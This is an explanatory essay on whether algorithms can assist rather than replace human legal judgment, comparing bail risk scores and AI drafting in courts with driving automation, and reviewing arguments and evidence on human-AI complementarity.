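# Whether algorithms can complement rather than replace human legal judgment in courts and in autonomous driving

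## What is the difference between assisting a decision and replacing it?

Algorithms now take part in decisions in court and on the road that the law used to leave to people alone. In courts, they score defendants for risk, search case law and draft rulings. In cars, they steer while a driver watches, or drive with nobody at the wheel. Many people think these systems should supplement human judgment, with a person still making the decision and taking responsibility for it. Courts have mostly followed this approach, but driverless taxi services have removed the driver and given people other jobs.

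At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases an arrested person without a deposit, and cash bail. At some hearings the judge sees the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that uses nine recorded facts to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge can follow the score, ignore it, or attach conditions such as drug testing or a stay-away order. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe these hearings, where they ran a trial of the tool.

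Suppose a delivery truck stops in front of a driverless taxi in San Francisco, and the only way round it is across a double yellow line. Traffic law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, attributes this example to Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Ludwick said that a human would go round the truck and that Waymo's cars now do so too.

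Both cases call for legal judgment, which is deciding how a legal rule or standard applies to particular facts, including when a departure from the rule is justified. A rule, such as a speed limit or a double yellow line, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves it to judgment in each case. The bail decision is closer to a standard, since the judge weighs public safety and the smooth running of the court against the burdens of jail. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) divides a trial into finding the facts and then applying the law to them. The taxi's problem divides the same way, with a factual question of whether the truck has stopped to unload or is waiting for a light, and a legal question of which of the two rules gives way if it has stopped to unload.

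The algorithm in Dane County assists by informing a human, who makes the decision, while the one in San Francisco replaces the human decision because its output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

### From information to final decision

Several other arrangements lie between those two. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) sets out a four-step scale for courts, modeled on similar scales for autonomous weapons and surgical robots. It has no separate step for drafting, but one is worth adding now that software can write a whole ruling.

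The most limited form of assistance is a tool that only supplies information. Examples are the PSA's scores, when a judge reads them alongside the charge sheet, and a lane-departure warning in a car.

A tool can go further and recommend a decision. In Dane County, a fixed formula combines the PSA's scores with other information, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or signature bond. A human decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of this step, the judge must justify overriding the recommendation but not following it, so following it takes less work. The closest equivalent in driving is a navigation app that proposes a turn, though that choice has little legal significance.

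In drafting for signature, a language model writes the ruling and a judge checks and approves it. Valvoda and colleagues discuss a version for the lower courts in which a legal expert reviews every decision the software produces. This makes sense only if reviewing a judgment is cheaper and faster than writing one. Driving has no equivalent because nobody has time to approve a braking manoeuvre before it happens. Instead, the system acts at once while a human watches and can interrupt. Amoroso and Tamburrini include a similar step for weapons but not for courts, where a decision rarely has to take effect within a second.

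In arrangements closer to replacement, software makes the decision and a human reviews it on appeal. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a binding decision that a human checks only if the affected party asks. They consider lighter human control suitable for cases such as orders to pay small sums based on electronic invoices. Valvoda and colleagues report a bolder proposal to replace county court judges in England with software and keep higher judges to hear appeals. This is loosely similar to cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then alert the driver to take over. In those cars the system triggers human involvement, whereas in court the losing party would. A collision also cannot be undone the way an appeal court can undo a payment order.

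At the far end, the software decides alone. Driverless taxis already do this in ordinary driving, though they can call for remote assistance, which is advice or permission from a distant human. For courts, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject automated decisions that are both binding and final, unless the decision concerns rights that people may waive and everyone concerned has given informed consent. The American tools are risk scores, and a human adjudicator still makes the final decision, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* when reviewing the research. Valvoda and colleagues therefore overstate the American case when they write that automated judges "already sentence people" in the United States and China.

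An algorithm's official role can differ from its role in practice. If a judge signs every draft it produces without reading it, the algorithm is making the decisions, even though the judge is officially the decision-maker. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have changed the decision. It is just as possible for a judge to distrust the tool and ignore good advice.

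### Who watches the road

Carmakers and regulators distinguish assisting a driver from replacing one using SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This engineering standard sorts driving automation into six levels, based on which parts of the driving the human does and which the system does.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who watches the road |
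|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | System, with a human ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | System |
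| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving wherever a typically skilled human could | System |

At Level 2 the human must watch the road the whole time, because the system can miss hazards altogether. This makes it a supervised driving system, even if the driver barely uses the controls. At Level 3 the human may look away but must respond to the system's prompts and notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension. A Level 4 system is driverless. Nobody in the car needs to watch or respond, and if something fails, or the car is about to leave the area or weather it can handle, the system itself brings the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

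The SAE levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next. They describe the role that the design gives the human, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 is still the driver. SAE adds that these roles are technical, not legal, and a court need not follow the levels when deciding who is liable.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 is less settled than the table suggests. After Waymo cars stopped in intersections and live traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the label should depend on what a car does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane, which a human driver would not do, it is arguably Level 3. On that view,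 some driverless cars are less independent than their level implies.

### How the systems work

A points-based risk score is the simplest of the three technologies, and "artificial intelligence" is a generous name for it. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes how researchers went through 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions to find the facts that best predicted missed hearings and new crime. They settled on nine, which APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the guide from a project that helps courts use the tool, lists in full. Eight concern the current charge or the person's criminal and court record, and the ninth is age at arrest. Each fact earns points, and different facts count towards different outcomes:

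- four facts feed the score for missing court, such as a pending charge or an earlier missed hearing;
- seven feed the score for any new arrest;
- five, among them a current violent charge, decide whether a "violence flag" appears.

The first two totals are converted to scales from 1 to 6. Each locality then writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. The weights seem to come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the designers appear to have rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could add them easily.

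The information a score omits matters as much as its inputs. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to use only administrative records, not anything the defendant says in an interview. Juvenile history does not count. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two. Someone first arrested at 22 who misses a hearing and returns on a warrant at 23 moves into a different age band and may get points for the missed hearing. These strict rules produce the same score whoever fills in the form, but they leave no room for the reason the person missed court.

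Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numerical weights so that the model can predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. To draft a ruling, the model repeats that prediction, starting from the instructions and documents that a user supplies. Earlier legal software worked differently. Valvoda and colleagues date the field's origins to the late 1950s and give Hypo, from 1988, as one of the earliest systems to encode the principles of reasoning from past cases explicitly. Such systems often used features that people had extracted from each case by hand, which was hard to keep up when any new court decision could change the law. Learning from documents avoids this labour, but the choice of documents shapes the result. Many public legal datasets consist of judgments, so models trained on them largely model judges and capture much less of the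 arguments that lawyers put forward. A judgment also gives the facts as the judge found them, so training on judgments alone exposes a model to little of the conflicting evidence that came before.

A driving system perceives its surroundings in real time through cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classifies the objects it detects, predicts where each will go, and plans a path and speed. An early fatal crash illustrates these stages. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) summarises the federal investigators' preliminary report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle whose path it could not predict with confidence. At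 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour and was relying on a safety driver, whom the system could not alert.

So one failure lay in classification and prediction, and another in a choice that people at the company had made well before that night. Waymo's crossing of the double yellow line also involves a choice made in advance. Ludwick told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". When a Waymo crosses the line, people at the company have already settled how it should handle that sort of conflict, and nobody at the scene has decided that the crossing is justified.

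### Accuracy, comparison and combination

People often confuse three questions about these systems: whether the algorithm is accurate, whether it outperforms the human, and whether the human decides better with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate them for courts. A tool can predict well without outperforming judges, and even if it does outperform them, it may not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

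Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a prediction tool. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. These tools therefore predict better than chance but still get many people wrong. The AUC also doesn't determine whether a court should treat a 20% risk or a 45% risk as high. Someone has to choose that threshold, which means trading off the jailing of harmless people against the release of dangerous ones.

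A judge and a prediction tool base their predictions on different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* stands for things missing from the record, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a meaningless feature of the defendant's manner. The judge therefore has more useful information than the tool but can also be misled by the noise. The evidence for comparing their predictions is also incomplete, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

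Testing whether judges decide better with the tool requires comparing decisions made with it and without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues chose at random which Dane County hearings came with the PSA, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Complementarity means that human and algorithm together make fewer or less serious errors than either would alone. Showing that an algorithm has a good AUC or outperforms the average judge does not establish this.

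The same distinction applies to cars. Accuracy is measured by how often a system misreads the road, breaks a traffic rule or crashes, within the conditions it was built for. Comparing it with humans requires crash rates for both on similar roads. Bindley reports that Waymo, whose cars had by then covered 100 million driverless miles, says they have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. This company figure bears on whether a driverless system is safer than a human driver. It doesn't measure whether a person drives more safely while supervising a Level 2 system, which has different abilities and depends on that person's attention. The Uber car's software had determined, late, that it should brake, and a human was behind the wheel, but together they failed to stop the car.

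Supervised cars also have a version of the selective labels problem. When a driver takes the wheel, nobody learns for certain whether the system would have avoided a crash. A low crash count for a supervised car may therefore reflect good software, or alert drivers making up for bad software.

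## Why might legal judgment have to stay with a human?

Some defenders of human judges would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in June 2026 that AI should never replace human judges. He accepts that AI can help a judge get through the documents in a complex fraud case, but he calls judging "an inherently human business" (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Appleby, who has studied how to regulate and support judges since 2012, also takes up the subject in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

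The arguments for keeping legal judgment with people concern reasons, unforeseen facts, how the law develops, accountability and authority. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

### Judging the result or the process

*Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 paper by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes a test for an AI judge, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average human judges decide the same cases, and a panel of experts reads all the opinions without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average contestant's do. To be persuaded, the panel must believe that the result is correct, not just that the opinion is well crafted. The standard is higher for more senior posts, so a program being considered for the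 Supreme Court would compete with experienced appellate judges. For disputes about facts, the contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

Volokh would first have the program write drafts for judges. If they found that they almost never had to revise its drafts, they could make it a judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. He accepts that most American courts would need a constitutional amendment first, because the constitution was written for human judges.

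On this view, the program's inner workings don't matter. Volokh imagines a Judge Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. Courts should prefer Robby if its opinions persuade more often.

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, replies that it also matters how a court reaches its decision. He starts with a view of the rule of law that favours machines, a "thin" one drawn from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, which leaves out democracy and human rights. On this view, laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must apply them. A machine that never gets tired or takes bribes might do well on the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence.

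Tasioulas thinks these requirements mainly serve rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for acting and follow the result. People can plan around a published law only if judges decide by it. Volokh is content with a decision that conforms to the law, meaning that it matches the law, even if the law did not guide it. Tasioulas wants compliance, meaning that the law guides the decision.

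### The reasons behind a decision

A litigant who loses can reasonably want to know why. On Tasioulas's account, the court owes that person the considerations that actually produced the decision, and a machine-learning system could fail to supply them in four ways:

- No explanation may be available, because the vendor keeps the algorithm secret or because its own engineers cannot follow it.
- The explanation may be too technical for the people it affects.
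- It may be an explanation of the wrong kind. Researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the photograph, which explains its answers without justifying them.
- The system may print a sound legal justification that played no part in producing the result.

Tasioulas illustrates the wrong kind of explanation with Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcomes of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. It may predict better than patent lawyers, but a law firm's name does not justify a ruling for its client.

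Volokh more or less accepts that an AI judge's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision. He says they support the decision but doesn't promise that they explain it. He thinks human judges are in much the same position, since people often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, agrees that a written judgment doesn't reveal the thinking behind it, and adds that expertise is little protection against rationalising. Tasioulas answers that people's shared nature helps them interpret one another, and that a human judge is at least capable of giving true reasons, even if they may fail to do so.

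Both sides have a point, because written reasons serve more than one purpose. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* stresses that they let the parties, appeal courts and the public scrutinise a decision. A well-argued opinion from a machine could allow this, since an appeal court tests the written reasoning. But reasons also assure the losing party that the judge was motivated by the law, and a machine's opinion offers less of that assurance. Even Volokh would condemn a judge who ruled to please voters, so motives seem to matter to him too, at least for human judges.

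The demand for true reasons counts against some kinds of assistance as well as against replacement, which may be more than its supporters want. If a judge signs a ruling that a language model drafted, the reasons in it may be ones the judge never had. Sumption would let judges use AI-generated material, but he wants them to check it for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy.

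### Unforeseen facts and changing law

Legislators cannot foresee every injustice their rules might cause. Equity here means departing from a rule to avoid such an unforeseen injustice, and mercy means leniency on compassionate grounds. For example, a judge can ask why a defendant missed a hearing and make allowance for a hospital stay. Sumption thinks this kind of attention depends on empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies".

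Not everyone wants judges to have such latitude. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Tasioulas has defended equity and mercy, but he leaves them out of his argument about AI because philosophers dispute their place in court and he regards them as separate from the rule of law. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein link discretion to noise, their term for unwanted variation between judgments. Tasioulas responds that a departure made for a good reason is not noise. He thinks the issue is how reliably judges recognise good reasons, which is partly an empirical question.

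Volokh would add compassion to the test. If the panel found a program's judgments wiser and more compassionate than human judges', he would accept them, even if nobody could call the program itself wise.

It is fair to call a points-based score rigid, but that complaint is weaker against a language model, which can read a hospital letter as easily as a criminal record. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, still thinks that people sense countless variations they cannot name, and he calls AIs "toys" compared with a brain of 86 billion neurons. His comparison is about today's machines, and a neuron count is poor evidence that people judge better.

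Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, reports that Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, thinks law could become "inhuman" without qualia, the felt quality of conscious experience. Quinlan found this quality missing when he used AI to turn his favourite poem into lyrics in the styles of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. Better performance by AI would not remove his worry. His argument assumes that machines lack experience and that a just decision requires it, though Volokh would reject the second assumption.

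Some cases also require a court to settle what the law is. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Alston and Lehr argue that computation cannot replace judgment in three classes of case. In cases of novelty, social or technological change produces facts that the law was not designed for. In cases of imprecision, everyone may agree on the facts and still not know which side of a legal line they fall on. In cases of incommensurability, the judge must weigh things that share no common scale. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, said in an interview with Andy Fitch that disputes that go to judgment instead of settling could usually go either way, so the quality of a decision often depends on how well its logic will serve in future cases.

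Volokh extends his proposal to judges who develop the law. His test seems least convincing here, because a panel of lawyers can report only what persuades them today and might reject a ruling that a later generation would admire. Human judges run the same risk when they try to persuade their colleagues.

Winter questions the claim that human judges are uniquely sensitive to changing social norms. He suspects that AI could detect such changes better, because it can draw on far more data than a judge's reading and acquaintances provide. He may be right, but a court that knows what most people think must still decide whether to follow them. Winter himself values independent courts partly because they protect minorities from majorities.

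Tasioulas is also concerned that if machines make the real decisions, people will lose the practice that keeps them good at legal reasoning, since discussing hypothetical cases is a weak substitute. They would then be less able to tell when the machines had made a mistake.

### Answerability and authority

A human judge can commit to upholding the law, to deciding cases by it, and to the view that a particular ruling is what it requires. Tasioulas thinks these commitments make the judge answerable to the person who loses, and that this has value even when the loser thinks the ruling is wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose an algorithm herself but found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even though they knew a human might make more errors.

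Volokh regards oaths and personal responsibility as means to fair, sound and efficient results, so he sees no need for either if a machine gives better results. Another reply is that people remain answerable for the machine because they chose its data, designed it and put it to use. Tasioulas agrees, but thinks that being answerable for a system in general differs from taking responsibility for a single decision about a particular person. Who should pay when a decision causes harm is a separate legal question.

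In practice, human judges may not be very answerable for their decisions. Volokh's impression is that most judges decline to discuss why they decided past cases as they did. Judges also decide many motions in a single line because they are too busy to write more, so litigants can blame the judge but have no reasoning to challenge. An AI judge could write a full opinion every time.

Sumption also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. But attitudes change, and Wu points out that an earlier generation would have found it odd to trust a computer to fly a plane or hand out cash. Volokh concedes that public rejection might be enough reason not to have AI judges, even if the public's reasons were bad. He expects trust to develop first in arbitration, where businesses could agree to use an AI arbitrator because it was quick and cheap.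 A consumer group and a business group could agree in advance on test cases and acceptable results.

The argument from authority needs a further premise, that people have good reason to want a fellow human as judge, because a population might accept machine judges and be wrong to do so. Lawyers Weekly quotes the former Australian judge James Allsop describing a court as protective state power in the hands of a human "delegate of the state". Tasioulas's version of this idea is reciprocity. He argues that citizens use their reason to follow the law, judges use the same capacity to apply it, and a trial brings the two together in a kind of dialogue. He borrows Plato's contrast between a doctor who explains the treatment and learns from the patient and one who only prescribes.

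Tasioulas and Volokh probably disagree most about whether that relationship has value apart from the decisions it produces. Tasioulas accepts that grossly unjust laws, or decisions that systematically depart from the law, could destroy that value.

### Delay, cost and inconsistency

One argument against reserving legal judgment for humans is that many people never get a hearing. Tasioulas himself cites OECD research that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the law, as well as backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. These figures are several years old, but the problem is plainly large. Volokh argues that AI judges would be cheaper and quicker and would open the courts to poor and middle-class litigants. Without them, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may get no decision at all. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge who is Master of the Rolls,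 has also urged lawyers and judges to embrace generative AI to improve access to justice, according to Neilson (2026), in *'Work with the grain'*.

However, language models also make text easy to produce, and Boughey (2026) points out in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Sumption expects the gains from AI to disappoint ministers. Backlogs are also primarily an argument for assisting judges rather than replacing them. Volokh grants that judges with AI staff could work much faster, and says the main advantage of replacing judges with AI is to escape human prejudice.

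The evidence that human judges are inconsistent is strong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of the US asylum system, which allocated applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Since chance decided who got which judge, differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. The authors divide such noise into three kinds:

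- occasion noise, when the same judge decides differently after, say, a football defeat;
- level noise, when some judges are harsher than others on average;
- pattern noise, when judges are harsh towards different groups.

Sunstein argues that an algorithm is consistent because the same code gives the same answer in identical cases. This is true of a points-based score, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently unless its operators prevent this. Consistent answers can also be wrong. If every court used the same biased program, it would harm people in all of them in the same way, not just those who appear before one biased judge.

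Programs are at least easier to test. Volokh suggests giving an AI judge the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex and making it forget the first attempt. Nobody can reliably do that with a human judge. Winter cites a simulation in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied an algorithm to New York bail cases. They estimated that it could have cut missed hearings and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. They found it could also have reduced racial disparities.

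Winter sees a democratic benefit here, which he calls transparency of options. Politicians would have to choose openly between less crime and less jailing, and he suspects this matters more than explaining individual decisions. But a defendant cannot appeal against a trade-off and still needs to know why the court applied it to them. Predicting whether a defendant will appear in court is also a much narrower task than deciding what a contract means, so success at bail is weak evidence that algorithms can judge in general.

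### Machines for easy cases, humans for hard ones

Wu prefers to compare algorithms in court to an autopilot that helps a pilot fly a plane, and he rejects what he calls the self-driving court. He argues that driving and medicine have fairly objective measures of success, but that in law the way a court reaches its decision is part of what makes the decision just.

Wu's model is the way large internet platforms handle banned content. Software blocks terrorist videos before they appear. If a user complains about an offensive joke, the complaint can go through several appeals and reach a human. Software handles the easy cases, and people give their limited attention to those that need discretion. Wu warns that this would only cut costs if it were done badly.

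Datzov (2024) is more willing to automate, arguing in *AI Jurisprudence* that machines can take over some responsibilities in some types of case. Datzov distinguishes AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. Many American judges now decide for themselves how to use AI without a sound understanding of it, so Datzov wants the judiciary to set a framework of "guided discretion" based on seven principles. Tasioulas also leaves room for some automation, saying that his argument is not an overall case against AI judges and that whether to use them may depend on the area of law and the resources available.

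Any scheme that leaves only the hard cases to humans depends on someone deciding which cases are easy. In Wu's example, the software sorts the cases first, and a human sees a borderline case only if somebody complains. This works for people who know the system has wronged them and have time to complain. If a tenant wrongly loses a dispute and gives up, the system records the case as easy and no human reviews it.

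Sorting cases can also call for legal judgment. A case may look routine until someone notices the one fact that makes the usual rule unjust, and a tool trained on past cases may be poor at detecting what is new. The *Commentary On John Tasioulas* (2024) mentions reports that Brazilian courts already use algorithms to identify abusive claims by detecting patterns in litigation. If a court did not read a claim closely because an algorithm had flagged it, the court would have left some of the judging to the algorithm.

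Other ways of sorting cases also have faults. A legislature could choose a category, such as debts below a certain sum. That is open and predictable, but a small debt can raise a new legal question or matter a great deal to the person who owes it. A judge could sort the cases, but doing so carefully would take much of the time automation was meant to save. The parties could choose for themselves, but someone who needs a quick decision may have little freedom to refuse automation.

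A defensible version would probably combine these methods. The legislature would define the category, either party could demand a human judge without paying or giving reasons, and judges would review a random sample of the closed cases to catch errors that nobody had complained about. It may also be better to sort tasks than cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a proposal for identifying the parts of a court's workflow where a high-performing model would not offend due process.

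### A perfectly accurate machine

Better AI would answer many of the objections. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), law professor Lyria Bennett Moses separates an AI judge's outputs from its outcomes and its processes. Progress can remove the complaints about outputs, which are that an AI judge may misread the law, learn bias from skewed data, fail on new facts, or be manipulated by litigants. Tasioulas wrote that no AI tool had passed anything like Volokh's test, but his chapter grew out of a 2021 lecture, which predates today's language models. Complaints about explanation might also partly fall away. Tasioulas allows that older expert systems, whose rules people can read, could meet some of them.

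The arguments from answerability and reciprocity would hold even if machines were perfectly accurate, and the loss of human skill could get worse as people came to rely on them. But the first two arguments still depend on a claim about what machines are. Tasioulas holds that neither present AI nor the general-purpose AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates can weigh up its own ends. In a footnote he asks why a genuinely superintelligent system would fail to recognise objective values. If such a system did recognise them and could commit itself to the law, much of his argument would weaken, though the system still might not count as a member of the litigant's political community.

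Accuracy also depends on there being a right answer. Even a perfectly accurate machine would have to choose between lawful answers when the law permits a range of sentences, or when a case requires weighing values that have no common scale. Someone would have to decide whether a machine should make that choice.

Winter is optimistic about discrimination and transparency, but he fears for judicial independence if AI replaces most judges. This is his main worry, and it grows as AI becomes more capable. He argues that courts without human judges would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislatures would feel entitled to write more specific rules and leave the courts less discretion. Voters would start to blame politicians for individual rulings, and even a government that believed in independent courts might give in to pressure to restrict the system. To change how a thousand human judges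 rule, a government has to persuade or replace them, but with AI judges it might need only to update one program.

Andrew Michaels, a legal scholar whom Winter discusses, fears that replacing human judges with algorithms would also shrink the community of lawyers and judges, leaving few people to notice abuses of power. Winter is less sure, because public attention might usefully shift from sensational cases to the laws themselves. No country has tried this, and he calls the outcome highly uncertain.

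Companies could gain influence over the courts as well. The Victorian Law Reform Commission counts freedom from commercial interests as part of judicial independence, and a court that buys its judgments from a supplier would struggle to show that it has this freedom. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 South African case, Judge Opperman stressed that the judiciary should keep control over how courts develop, buy and use AI. The concern also applies to AI that only assists judges, if most of a country's judges come to rely on drafts from the same company.

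## When do a human and an algorithm decide better together?

A court may keep a human judge for reasons other than accuracy, but it still has to decide whether to give that judge an algorithm. The hope is that each will catch the other's mistakes. That depends on how often they make the same mistakes and on what the judge does when they disagree.

In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm uses only the recorded facts *X*, while the judge also uses unrecorded facts *U* and is affected by noise. Suppose a defendant has a high risk score because she missed a hearing last year. A judge who overrides the score after learning that she was in hospital that day is using *U*, but one who overrides it because she is well spoken is probably responding to noise. The court record would show the same override in both cases. Adding the judge improves on the algorithm only if most overrides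 occur in cases where *U* matters, and some bail judges do seem to do this.

### Counting the overrides

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases whose correct answers later become known, an algorithm working alone gets 200 wrong and a judge working alone gets 250 wrong. These include 100 cases that both get wrong. If the judge accepts the answer whenever the two agree, whether they do better together depends on how the judge handles their disagreements. Among the cases where only the algorithm is wrong, *r* is the share in which the judge correctly overrides it. Among the cases where only the judge is wrong, *w* is the share in which the judge wrongly overrides the algorithm.

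| Who is wrong alone | Cases | Errors that remain when they work together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 650 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | 100 − 100*r* |
| Only the judge | 150 | 150*w* |

The total is 200 − 100*r* + 150*w*, so the pair beats the algorithm only if *r* is more than 1.5 times *w*.

With *r* at 0.6 and *w* at 0.5, the judge corrects 60 of the algorithm's errors but introduces 75 new ones. The total is 215 errors, fewer than the judge makes alone but more than the algorithm makes alone. A study that only compared judges with and without the tool would correctly report an improvement, but it would not show that the algorithm did better by itself. If *w* falls to 0.2, the judge introduces only 30 new errors and the total drops to 170, which is lower than either the judge's or the algorithm's total alone.

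A judge who overrides indiscriminately, so that *r* equals *w*, can never beat this algorithm, because the algorithm is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements. Even a judge who overrides only when the algorithm is wrong cannot remove the errors that both make. If they shared 180 errors instead of 100, perhaps because the judge relied mostly on the criminal record, the best possible total would be 180 errors, and *r* would have to exceed 3.5 times *w* for the judge to improve on the algorithm. A less accurate judge could therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if the less accurate judge notices things the algorithm misses.

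This count treats all errors alike. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is much worse than releasing a risky one might prefer 215 errors to 200 if the 215 included fewer wrongful jailings.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general result that when the algorithm is more accurate than the human and any answer they agree on is final, the pair beats both of its members if and only if the human's correct overrides of the algorithm outnumber the wrong ones. They then looked at seven sets of medical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in some studies) and made a final decision. The pair did better than either party alone in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI.

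The knee-scan study shows how the other four failed. Radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and radiologists with the AI 77%. When only the AI was wrong, the radiologists kept their correct answer about 91% of the time, which is an excellent *r*. But when only the radiologists were wrong, they kept their answer about 84% of the time. That made 202 correct overrides and 238 wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts suggest otherwise. Clinicians in all four studies usually corrected the AI when they had the right answer, and they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

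### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring can be combined. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

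People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever party was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either party alone when the human was the stronger one (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible. A much stronger algorithm also leaves people few errors to correct and many right answers to wrongly override.

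The results also varied by type of task. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a judge does with bail. There was a gain of 0.19 on open-ended creative tasks, which are closer to drafting a ruling, but that estimate came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero.

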